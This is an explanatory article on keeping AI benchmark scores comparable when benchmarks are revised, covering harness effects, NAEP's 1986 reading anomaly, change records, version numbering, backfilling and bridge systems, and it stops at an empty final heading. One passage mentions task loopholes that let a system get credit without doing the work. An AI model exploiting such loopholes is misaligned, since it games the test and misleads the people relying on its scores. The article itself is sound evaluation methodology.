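# Keeping AI benchmark scores comparable when the benchmark is revised or replaced

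## Why a changed benchmark can look like a change in AI progress

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks together with a method for running AI systems on them and scoring the results. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a system, and researchers, investors and governments compare those scores over months and years to judge how fast AI is improving. They are assuming that the benchmark has stayed the same, but maintainers often repair tasks, change graders, add harder problems, or retire the whole set and publish a successor. Part of the rise or fall in scores then comes from the change in the benchmark, and the scores alone don't show how much.

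### What produces a score

Suppose a system scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each task consists of a real software project and a description of something to fix. A program called the *harness* presents the task to the system, gives it tools such as a command line, and collects the code it writes. The attempt ends according to limits on time and on tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A *grader* then decides whether the output counts as correct. SWE-bench Verified uses a suite of software tests as the grader, while other benchmarks use a person or a second AI model. Finally, a scoring rule turns the 500 verdicts into one number, and sets how many attempts each task gets and how to treat an attempt that crashed. The tasks, harness, limits, grader and scoring rule together make up the *instrument*, which is everything that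 produces the score apart from the system tested.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, has measured how much some of these components affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025. Prompt wording mattered far less on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One open model averaged between 74% and 80% across various prompts and sampling settings, about as much variation as Epoch AI saw when it repeated a single set-up.

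Routine details of how a benchmark is run also affect scores. Some companies that host open models cut answers off below the token limit they advertise, and a truncated answer usually gets no credit. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of problems with the computing environment. Scoring rules matter too. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it counted a request that kept failing after several retries as a wrong answer, but it normally clears such errors before reporting scores on its public site, so the same system with the same answers can get two different scores.

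Whether the harness counts as part of the system being tested or part of the benchmark is partly a choice. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that comparisons of language models should hold the harness fixed, while comparisons of finished products should let each product use its own. Both comparisons are legitimate, but if a trend switches from one to the other partway through, improvements in the harness will look like improvements in the model.

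### One difference with two sources

Write S(A, old) for the score of an older system A on the old version of a benchmark, and S(B, new) for the score of a newer system B on the new version. People who read a trend across the revision are looking at

S(B, new) − S(A, old).

Adding and subtracting the score that A would get on the new version splits this into two parts:

[S(B, new) − S(A, new)] + [S(A, new) − S(A, old)].

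When an older system was scored on the original benchmark and a newer one on the revised version, the difference between their published scores gives only the sum of two changes. One is the change in the system, which is the difference between the two systems' scores on the same version. The other is the change in the benchmark, which is the difference between one system's scores on the two versions.

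In an invented example, a system called Alder scored 50% on version 1 of a benchmark, and its successor, Birch, scored 62% on version 2.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50 | ? |
| Birch | ? | 62 |

Birch's score is 12 points higher than Alder's. If Alder would also have scored 50 on version 2, all 12 points are progress. If it would have scored 62, there was no progress, and if it would have scored 70, Birch is the weaker system. The two published scores fit all three cases equally well. Running each system a thousand times would make those scores more precise, but it would not fill the two empty cells.

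Suppose Alder scores 58 on version 2. By that measure, the revision added 8 points and the new system added 4. Suppose also that Birch scores 55 on version 1. By that measure, the revision added 7 points and the new system added 5. The estimates differ because the revision raised Alder's score slightly more than Birch's. A one-point difference is probably harmless, but if it were large, no single number would describe the revision's effect. Zhu and colleagues point out that anyone who adds a post-revision result to an older leaderboard is assuming that the revision affects all systems about equally, and the evidence on harnesses counts against that assumption.

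A *bridge system* is a system that somebody runs on both versions of the benchmark. It need not be Alder or Birch. If the developer has withdrawn Alder, evaluators can use a third system, but they must then assume that Alder's score would have changed by a similar amount.

### Why benchmarks change anyway

The easiest way to keep scores comparable is to leave the benchmark unchanged, but this stops working once systems solve nearly every task. Scores then cluster near the maximum, and a much better system can gain only a point or two. This is called *saturation*, and the usual response is to add harder tasks.

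Other tasks turn out to be broken. Epoch AI describes environments with bugs that make a task impossible, and others with loopholes that let a system get credit without doing the work. Answers also leak. A system that can search the web during the test may find the original dataset, or a site that has copied parts of it, so maintainers have to keep adding to a list of blocked sites. The software used to run the benchmark also goes out of date. Zhu and colleagues note that providers change their interfaces, environments drift, and maintainers update graders and fix bugs in the harness.

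A benchmark can change even when nobody revises it, so an unchanged version number is weak evidence that the benchmark is the same. For example, BrowseComp tests finding information on the web but has no fixed collection of pages, so a score depends on the search service and the state of the web on the day of the run. BrowseComp-Plus, a later variant, supplies a fixed collection for this reason.

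School tests need revising for similar reasons. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) gives examples from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what pupils know. After its first mathematics assessment, in 1972–73, NAEP published about half of the questions. It never reused published questions, so it had to keep writing new ones. Some of the content also became outdated, such as computation with a slide rule, which was in the first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds.

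Revisions differ in how much of the original benchmark they keep. A *correction* fixes faulty tasks, a grader or the harness to make the benchmark measure what it was meant to. An *extension* keeps the existing tasks and adds more, usually harder ones. A *replacement* uses a new set of tasks, sometimes under the old name. These labels describe what the maintainer meant to do and are a poor guide to how much scores will change. For example, correcting a grader that had been rejecting valid answers could shift scores more than adding a few dozen tasks.

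Whether a revision is a correction, an extension or a replacement affects how the two versions can be connected. Corrections and extensions normally leave *common tasks*, which appear unchanged in both versions. A replacement may leave none, and then only bridge systems, which are run on both versions, can connect them. Educational testing uses similar methods. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a chapter of the field's standard handbook, describes designs in which the same people take both forms of a test, and others in which two different groups take different forms that share a set of anchor questions.

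### How strong a link is

A *crosswalk* is a measured relation between scores on the old version and scores on the new one, with its uncertainty and limits. Some crosswalks support much stronger conclusions than others. The statistician Paul Holland sorts the links between tests into predicting, scale aligning and equating. Most of the confusion about converted scores seems to come from treating weak links as strong ones.

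*Equating* is the strongest form of score linking. An examiner can equate two forms of a driving-theory test if both follow the same plan and measure the same knowledge equally well. Once the scores are converted, nobody needs to know which form a learner took. Moses therefore uses the word only for alternate forms of a single test. Dorans writes in *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments* that anyone who wants to use scores interchangeably has to equate them first.

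A *concordance* is a table that matches scores on two tests that are related but not interchangeable. A familiar American example matches the SAT with the ACT, two college admission tests with different content. A college can use the table to set roughly equivalent cut-offs, but a particular applicant may do noticeably better on one test than the table predicts. Some cases are intermediate. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) uses the word "calibration" for linking tests that share a framework but differ in length or statistical behaviour, such as a short screening form and the long form it comes from. A small subset of a large AI benchmark is related to the full set in much the same way.

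*Prediction* is weaker still. The glossary *Linking and Equating Terminology* compares it to predicting weight from height. Tall people are heavier on average, but a doctor would not record a weight predicted from height as a patient's actual weight. Predictions also shrink towards the average, so if a leaderboard mixes predicted scores for old systems with measured scores for new ones, the best old systems will tend to come out too low, and progress will look faster than it was.

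Equating is a reasonable option when a revision repairs only a handful of tasks. When a replacement introduces new kinds of task, the scores can probably support a concordance at best, and perhaps only a rough prediction if just two or three bridge systems have been run on both benchmarks.

### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The best-documented case of a change in a test that looked like a change in ability comes from NAEP. In the 1980s the Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran the programme under contract, testing about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 in each round. When ETS analysed the 1986 reading results, it found that the scores of 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped steeply since 1984.

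Hardly anyone at NAEP believed the drop in reading scores was real. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported their reasons. Thirteen-year-olds showed no similar drop, and neither did scores in the other school subjects covered by the same assessment. Test publishers and state officials had seen nothing similar in their own data. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, thought that a real drop of that size would have been obvious to everybody. His staff held back the trend report and looked for a cause. They even considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing.

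The assessment itself had changed between the two rounds, in ways that had not seemed important. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) had listed some of the changes in advance: a new definition of which pupils belonged to an age group, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and four subjects in the assessment. NAEP grouped questions into blocks and blocks into booklets, and in 1986 reading questions carried over from 1984 appeared in different positions and alongside different questions.

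Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they could not rule out the changes in the assessment or estimate their effect from the data they had. The empty cells in the table above create the same problem for AI systems that these researchers faced with pupils.

Without those cells, the experts had to argue about which explanation was more plausible. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that an Education Department panel led by Edward Haertel, a Stanford education professor, blamed the test. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had answered more background questions, which may have hurt weaker readers in particular; the gap between weak and strong pupils had widened. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high.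 One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and pointing to changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast. He may well have been right, but his reply couldn't settle the matter.

In a 1988 experiment, NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 tests to comparable groups of pupils, so any difference between the groups' results, apart from chance, would come from the tests. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) presents the analysis, which Rothman (1990) summarised in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. Reading proficiency had slipped slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The large declines in the 1986 results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context.

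So Chall was right to a small extent, because some of the apparent collapse was a real decline. The explanation remained incomplete. The 1990 analysis described its results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of the trend. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, wrote that the drop resulted "in part" from the new order and context of the questions. In 2016, Haertel also attributed much of the drop to these changes but doubted that anyone would ever fully explain it.

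This case is uncomfortable for benchmark maintainers because the difficulty of these common tasks changed even though their wording stayed the same. Difficulty depended on where a question appeared and how much time pressure pupils were under when they reached it. NAEP's *Context Effects*, a page of its technical documentation, concludes that such changes can add unacceptably large errors when measuring small changes over time. An AI system often gets each task in a fresh session, so neighbouring tasks should matter less. But a new harness or a tighter token limit alters the conditions of an unchanged task in much the same way.

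Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick of ETS, the lead investigators, drew a lesson that testing specialists still repeat: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The 1990 analysis also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Beaton did not take the maxim literally, which would have meant keeping the slide rule in the mathematics test permanently. In a passage that Haertel quotes, he described a tension between keeping procedures constant to estimate change and improving them with the best available technology.

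When NAEP changes its procedures, it runs a *bridge study*, conducting the assessment twice at the same time, once with the new procedures and once with the old, usually on a smaller sample. If the difference between the results is small enough to ignore, the trend line continues. If it isn't, NAEP has an estimate of its size. NAEP has to rely on comparable samples of pupils because it can't test the 17-year-olds of 1984 again at that age. A benchmark maintainer can give both versions to the same AI system, as long as that system is still running.

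## Listing what changed and choosing how to keep results comparable

A bridge system shows how far scores moved between two versions. To explain the movement, maintainers also need a record of everything that changed, which they should write while they still remember what they did. The record should include small changes, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter, as NAEP found in 1986.

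WorkBench is a set of 690 office tasks, such as moving a meeting or emailing a customer, which an AI agent carries out in a simulated workplace. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) lists the faults corrected in the original 2024 version. In 56 charting tasks, the grader had rejected correct charts because of the end date in the filename. Ten email tasks had displayed line breaks as a backslash and an "n", so an agent that copied the text exactly failed. Some tasks required finding the person with the fewest assignments, but the search tool returned at most five results. One task required a meeting to run past 6 p.m., against its own instructions.

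To measure the combined effect, Styles and Miller scored GPT-4, the best system of 2024, on both versions in the same way. It got 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. The original paper had reported 43%, and the six-point difference from the 49% rerun probably comes from a new harness that no longer loses attempts to badly formatted tool calls. Claude Fable 5, the best system in the 2026 runs, scored 98%. That is 55 points above GPT-4's published score but only 41 above its score on the corrected version, so about a quarter of the apparent progress came from changes to the benchmark and how it was run.

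### The change record

A good record has a line for every part of the benchmark, including the parts that stayed the same, because a missing line could mean either that the part is unchanged or that nobody checked it. This example describes an invented revision. Its last column covers *re-grading*, which means scoring stored outputs with a different grader, without running the system again.

| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 | Tasks affected | Is re-grading enough? |
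|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks added | – | 40 harder tasks | 40 | No, there are no old outputs |
| Tasks removed | – | 6 that relied on a closed website | 6 | Yes, by leaving them out |
| Tasks reworded | Unit missing | Unit stated | 9 | No |
| Answers | 4 errors | Corrected | 4 | Yes |
| Grader | Exact match | Accepts equivalent fractions | 120 | Yes |
| Prompt | Template 3 | Template 3 | 0 | Not needed |
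| Tools | Command line | Command line and browser | All | No |
| Harness | Build 1.8 | Build 2.0 | All | No |
| Time and token limits | 30 minutes, 200,000 tokens | 60 minutes, 200,000 tokens | All | No |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 4, averaged | All | No, three are missing |
| Crashed runs | Count as wrong | Repeat, then report separately | All | No, crashed runs need repeating |
| Aggregation | Average over tasks | Average over five subjects | All | Yes |
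| Statistical model | None | Ability estimate that allows for task difficulty | All | Yes |

The last two lines, both part of the scoring rule, are easy to forget. Some benchmarks replace the average with an estimate from a statistical model fitted to everyone's results, so changing that model can change every score without changing any verdict.

Re-grading stored outputs is enough when a change affects only the grading, as a new answer key does. An evaluator can apply the new key even to outputs that are years old. Re-grading is not enough after a change to the prompt, tools or time limit, because the system might have produced different outputs under the new conditions.

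A single correction to *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) involved both situations. Epstein asks a system each of the benchmark's 142 questions on Australian clinical rules twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. In October 2026 he corrected an out-of-date answer about acute rheumatic fever. He rescored the stored replies to the question asked alone, but he now lists the replies to the version with the rule text as unmeasured, presumably because that prompt had contained the outdated rule.

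The record should also include how the evaluator accessed each system. Epstein ran three Claude models through a subscription instead of the programming interface he used for the rest, and he shows them in a separate block of his results. The access method can make a large difference to scores. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on a customer-service benchmark.

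Another useful entry is the share of runs that reached the grader. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a harness whose conversations often ended without triggering grading. The grader scored only 51% of the conversations, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures.

Each published score needs a record of the run that produced it. Epoch AI internally links every evaluation to the exact revision of the code that ran it. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a shared format for such records, with fields for the settings, individual results and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test.

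### Version numbers that mark comparability

Most readers will never open a change record, so the version number should show whether they need to. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 evaluations, and gives each one a two-part version such as 3-A. Under the rules in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could alter a model's results, such as new data, a new prompt or a bug fix that affects scoring. The letter advances when a change affects how people call the evaluation. For example, renaming a setting from "max_toks" to "max_tokens" breaks old scripts but keeps old scores comparable. The two parts move independently and never go back, so 1-C can become 2-C or 2-D but not 2-A.

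A change in the version number also requires a changelog entry. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, an entry lists a version only if the change altered it, so readers can skim the changelog for breaking changes.

A benchmark's results can stop being comparable several times within a few months. MLE-bench consists of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. According to the changelog in Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench*, its version number rose from 2 to 7 between 16 February and 21 April 2026. One increase came from dropping an unavailable competition, and another came from a new default agent, whose prompts include an extra sentence reminding the model to submit. Readers can't tell from the version number alone which of these changes would affect scores more.

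Assigning the number also takes judgement. In April the maintainers fixed a bug that had let simultaneous runs with different hardware settings overwrite each other's configuration files. They left the number at 6, although some earlier runs may have used the wrong hardware.

Even so, a mark that may be wrong is better than no mark. In release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the developers changed the grading criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. They listed the fixes in the changelog but did not warn that the changes could affect comparability. When Liu applied the new criteria to older outputs, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

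Other projects have different rules for versions and comparisons. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, permits comparisons only between results from the same official release. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) requires a new release for a corrected label but not for a new leaderboard entry. *EvEMTBench* (2026), which tests machine learning for protecting power grids, keeps the old version number for parts that a revision doesn't change and for their results. This approach keeps the most earlier results usable, but it only works if the maintainers know which results depend on which parts. A change to a shared harness or prompt usually affects every result, and in that case the OSWorld 2.0 rule is safer.

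### A longer timeout and a newer model

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example of a user who overlooks the version number. The user runs GPT-4o on MLE-bench, upgrades the software and then runs GPT-5. GPT-4o makes a valid submission in 90.9% of competitions and GPT-5 in 95.5%. But the first run used version 3-A and the second used 4-B, which raised the time limit to six minutes per competition, so the extra time may explain GPT-5's higher score.

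The maintainers then show that running GPT-4o on the new version and GPT-5 on the old one fills the empty cells of the table for Alder and Birch.

| Valid submissions | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

The original comparison gave GPT-5 a lead of 4.6 points. When both models are scored on the same version, its lead is 3.1 or 3.5 points, depending on the version, so the longer timeout accounts for about a quarter to a third of the original lead. The maintainers state that these scores are illustrative, not findings about either model. With standard errors of 4 to 7 points, real scores this close would not show which model is better, even on one version.

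In a companion example, Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* compares the two versions using only GPT-4o. The model makes valid submissions at the same rate on both, but its medal rate rises from 18.2% to 31.8%. That rise is also within the noise, but it illustrates how a change can affect one measure without affecting another.

### Changes that nobody recorded

People outside a project can often detect an unrecorded change to a benchmark by comparing copies of its leaderboard, because a released model's weights stay fixed. If many scores change on the same day, the benchmark or the way it is scored has almost certainly changed, whereas if only one model's score changes, somebody may have rerun that model.

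*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) needed consistent scores for hundreds of models from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that has rescaled its main index several times without renaming it. The paper compares archived copies of the company's leaderboard and treats a benchmark as a new version when the scores of more than half of its models changed and the median change was at least one percentage point.

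The rule misses small changes and any change that maintainers apply only to new entries, which leaves the old scores as they were. To catch such changes, an evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and run it on the benchmark every month with the same settings. A shift larger than the usual variation between runs suggests that the benchmark has changed. Where the maintainers publish full outputs, an outsider can also recompute the scores, which is how Liu found the ungraded conversations without running any models.

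### What to save before switching off the old version

Maintainers should keep the original task files, prompts, harness and grader code unchanged. *OSWorld 2.0* does this with a *manifest*, a short file that lists the version of every component in a release. To correct a release, the developers issue a new manifest and leave the old one unchanged. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also records the version of the code that interprets a model's actions, the policy on random seeds, and a *hash* of the task list. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the list.

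Many tasks run in *containers*, packaged copies of the software environment. Saving the finished container is safer than saving the instructions for building it, since a rebuild may download newer software. But a saved container doesn't preserve material that a task downloads while running. Terminal-Bench (2026) kept its containers unchanged, yet nine of its 89 tasks fetched material from the internet that had changed by the time the team prepared version 2.1. Maintainers therefore also need copies of whatever the tasks download, where licences allow it.

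Builds of the software under test can disappear too. *BC-Bench* (2026), a programming benchmark for the business software Business Central, runs each task on a numbered release because automatic builds are available only briefly. It also checks weekly for tasks that later patches have broken.

The outputs matter most, because they are the hardest to recreate. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) recommend saving a full record of each attempt: the task, the state of the environment, every action, the files produced, the timing and any failures. A final answer may be enough to re-grade a multiple-choice question, but an evaluator needs the edits to re-grade an agent that edits a database. The log should also show who made each entry. Liu found archived records in which the grader's actions were mixed in with the agent's. Known faults should be listed in a file inside the archive,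 because a notice on a website won't reach people who have already downloaded the archive.

Maintainers can't archive most commercial systems because developers sell access but keep the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically announce a model's retirement eleven months after release and stop serving it sixteen months after release. That leaves about five months after the announcement to run the model on both versions of the benchmark, so a maintainer planning a revision should first check the retirement dates and run the systems closest to withdrawal.

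### Five ways to keep results comparable

To *backfill* is to run older systems on the new version of a benchmark so that all results come from the same version. Styles and Miller did this for WorkBench with 24 models released since 2023. Their cost figures imply a total of about $1,300 at list prices, which is cheap for a benchmark. But costs vary widely. The leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* lists single runs of 50 tasks at prices from $0.31 to $180, although Liu found that its cost column counts some calls twice. Backfilling also changes what an older model's score means. GPT-4 with a 2026 harness is a better agent than anyone measured in 2024, so its backfilled score is useful for comparing models but not for tracing the history of the products people could use.

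A partial backfill can save most of the money. When Epstein changed nine questions to multiple choice, he reran his 25 models only on those nine instead of all 142. This works when each task runs separately and the rest of the benchmark hasn't changed.

The opposite approach is to freeze the old version and run new systems on it. In Inspect Evals, a user finds the last revision of the code before the version changed, installs it, and confirms the version number before running the benchmark. Freezing suits someone who has many old results and a few new systems to add, or an auditor checking a published claim. But it also keeps every known fault. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 tasks, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness rose by 12.1%, so anyone who stayed on version 2.0 would continue to underrate that system. Freezing may also become impossible. Kaggle no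 longer lets new users accept the rules of two MLE-bench competitions, so someone starting today can't run the version that included them.

In an overlap period, maintainers run both versions on every new system for some months, much as NAEP does in a bridge study. This roughly doubles the cost of evaluation during that time, but every system tested becomes a bridge system. Zhu and colleagues suggest presenting the versions as one linked series if scores shift by similar amounts and the systems' ranking stays the same, and as separate series otherwise. Overlap suits closely watched benchmarks. It fails if the old version is saturated or if the systems released in those months are all about equally strong.

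Android Bench's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 8 July 2026 the maintainers moved Google's benchmark to a new framework, added Claude Fable 5 and several other models, and archived others, including Claude Opus 4.6. Unless some systems ran on both frameworks as an overlap, nobody can separate the new models' progress from the effect of the move.

Re-grading takes the least work because nobody has to run a system again, but it can introduce errors. It suits anyone who has the full outputs and has changed only the answer key, the grader or the scoring rule.

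The remaining choice is to start a new series. With release 2.0.0, τ²-bench's developers put the new results on a separate tab of their leaderboard and warned readers not to compare them with the old ones. Starting a new series requires no extra runs, and some series can't be joined. But progress across the break can't be measured, perhaps permanently if the old systems become unavailable. A maintainer who starts a new series for lack of money should still save the outputs and run two or three bridge systems.

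| Choice | Prefer it when | Cost | What stays comparable | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfill | Old systems still run and the benchmark is cheap | One new run per old system | All systems that anyone reruns | Developers have withdrawn important systems |
| Freeze | There are many old results and few new systems | One old-version run per new system | All results on the old version | The old version is saturated, faulty or no longer runs |
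| Overlap | Many people follow the trend | Two runs per new system for some months | Both series, with a measured gap between them | Too few systems, or too similar in strength |
| Re-grade | Only answers, grader or scoring rule changed | Computing time, plus checks | All systems with full stored outputs | Prompts, tools or limits also changed |
| New series | The new version measures something else | No extra runs | Results within each series | Readers need a trend across the break |

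## Choosing which AI systems to run on both versions

WorkBench's 2026 revision had a single bridge system, GPT-4, which gained eight points from the corrections. One system's gain doesn't establish whether a newer, cheaper or differently built system would have gained the same amount. Converting old scores for a range of systems requires several bridge systems that resemble them.

### What the set should cover

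The bridge systems should span the range of scores that need converting. If the old leaderboard runs from 30% to 90% and the bridge systems only cover 70% to 90%, any conversion below 70% is an extrapolation. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of translation between Japanese and English, scores each new system against a fixed set of 20 reference models. Its developers chose them from a pool of nearly 200, deliberately mixing strong and weak models to avoid a cluster at the top. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) takes eight reference models from each half-year, also at several levels of ability, because a method that always gave high estimates would look accurate if every reference model were strong.

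Choosing by half-year also spreads out the training dates. This matters because a model trained after the old version came out may have had that version's answers in its training data.

Models from one developer tend to share training data and ways of calling tools, so a revision will probably affect their scores in similar ways. If an evaluator picks two models from each of seven developers, and the score changes between versions have a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, the 14 models give about as much information on the average change as nine unrelated models would.

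The set also needs both reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and models that answer directly. A change in the time or token limit can badly lower the reasoning models' scores without affecting the others. *CARE-MH* (2026) had to raise the output limit when it reran several mental-health benchmarks with newer models, because the reasoning often used up the limit and left an incomplete or empty answer. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a similar problem with timeouts, which can make a slow reasoning model look offline.

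Finally, the set should include the systems behind published claims about progress. If a headline compares two systems, such as Alder and Birch, running both on both versions fills all four cells of their table, so nobody has to assume that their scores changed between versions by the same amount as the average system's.

### What goes wrong with only the leaders

The current leading systems are easy to get and are the ones people care about most, but they may all score near the top of the benchmark. On the corrected WorkBench, the four best systems score between 95% and 98%, while the other 20 score as low as 31%. A bridge built from only the top four would measure the revision's effect only on systems that solve nearly every task.

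Suppose 10% of the tasks in the old version were impossible and the new version repairs them. A system that solves 98% of solvable tasks rises from about 88% to 98%. An older system that solves 30% of them rises only from 27% to 30%, because it fails most of the repaired tasks. If only the stronger system is run on both versions, and its gain of almost ten points is added to the older system's 27%, the result is about 37%, seven points too high. The older system then looks better than it was, and progress since then looks too small.

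Other changes cause an error in the opposite direction. WorkBench's 2024 harness had to find tool calls in free text, and Styles and Miller report that badly formatted calls dominated that year's failures. Leading models no longer make this mistake. If the maintainers ran only current leading models on both versions, they would therefore see almost no gain from the new harness, even though the old one had lowered earlier models' scores. For each line of the change record, the maintainers can ask which kinds of system the change would help or hurt, and include some of those systems in the set.

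There is some evidence that a widely quoted measure of AI progress shifted unevenly when it was revised. METR, a research organisation, publishes the *time horizons* of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that had horizons on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's measure. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the new horizons against the old ones on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), which means that a system with twice another's horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. The interval almost reaches 1, so the evidence is modest, but if the slope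 is right, a correction based only on the strongest systems would overstate the horizons of the early ones.

### Withdrawn models and names that move

The ideal set usually includes systems that no longer run. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of those that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% relied on at least one that the developer had shut down by June 2026. (A *closed* model is one whose weights the developer keeps.)

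Shutdown dates can be very close. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 22 January 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026, so researchers can probably no longer repeat Styles and Miller's June comparison through the ordinary interface.

Companies give little notice before they shut a model down. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, but its own list shows three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates that 82% of the code changes moving applications off retired models came after the shutdown date. Developers can still fix an application then by switching it to another model, but benchmark maintainers who miss the date lose a bridge system.

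It may still be possible to run a model after its developer shuts it down. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some Claude models on their cloud platforms, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but gives no date. It acknowledges that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies".

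Developers usually recommend a replacement for a retired model, and *CARE-MH* used those replacements. This keeps a benchmark running, but a replacement is a different system, so it can't substitute for the original in a crosswalk.

The same error can go unnoticed when a model's name stays the same. According to OpenAI's changelog, the name "chat-latest" began to point to a different model on 24 November 2026, and OpenAI will keep updating it. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes Gemini names that switch automatically to the newest stable release. If an evaluator uses such a name to run the old version of a benchmark in October and the new one in December, an improvement in the model will make the new version look easier. The method in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* assumes that a system's ability never changes, so it treats the name as a separate system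 each time the weights behind it are updated.

Evaluators should run models under dated names, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and record those names. Few people seem to do this. Dong and colleagues found an exact version in only 14% of mentions of closed models. An old score labelled just "GPT-4o" could belong to any of at least three releases from 2024, so the evaluator should rerun a known release on the old version of the benchmark instead of using the published score.

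### Systems that one harness cannot run

Some models are still online but work with only one of the two harnesses. WorkBench's 2026 harness requires structured tool calls, which rules out many older models. Keeping the text-based harness for those models would bring back the difference that the revision removed. An old harness can also stop working, as one built on OpenAI's Assistants API did when OpenAI closed that API in August 2026.

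Providers also remove settings. Many benchmarks fix the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface rejects any request that sets it, and earlier versions reject non-default values for recent models. The effect on scores depends on the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that, in one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at its recommended temperature and 20% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both settings.

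It is worth trying each candidate on a few tasks in both harnesses before relying on it. The trial should log refused requests separately from wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter can block a request before it reaches the model, and that a score based only on answers counts the blocked request as a failure.

### Open-weight models as durable bridges

Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can continue to use it, but a hosting company can stop offering it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* measured eight hosted model variants, and a month later four were no longer available, including a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. An evaluator should therefore store the weights. Zhu and colleagues note that identical weights can produce different outputs in different software, so the evaluator should also store the software that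 runs them.

Open-weight models don't cover the full range of scores, however. On WorkBench, the six that Styles and Miller tested scored between 38% and 88%, and six closed systems scored higher than the best of them. No open-weight system scored in the top ten points of the scale, where people make current claims about progress. The gap is wider for METR's time horizons. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, 26 had a time horizon, and all 26 were closed.

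Researchers' habits could make this worse. Dong and colleagues found that models with seven or eight billion parameters account for 44% of the mentions of open-weight models of known size. These models are cheap to run, but they would probably all score near the bottom on a hard agent benchmark.

Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models. As a cautious first step, maintainers could run both open and closed systems on the two versions and compare the average score change for each group among systems with similar scores. If the changes agree, maintainers can probably rely more on the open-weight panel to link scores at the next revision. If they differ, maintainers will need to include closed systems at every revision and should plan around those systems' retirement dates.

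### More systems or more repeats

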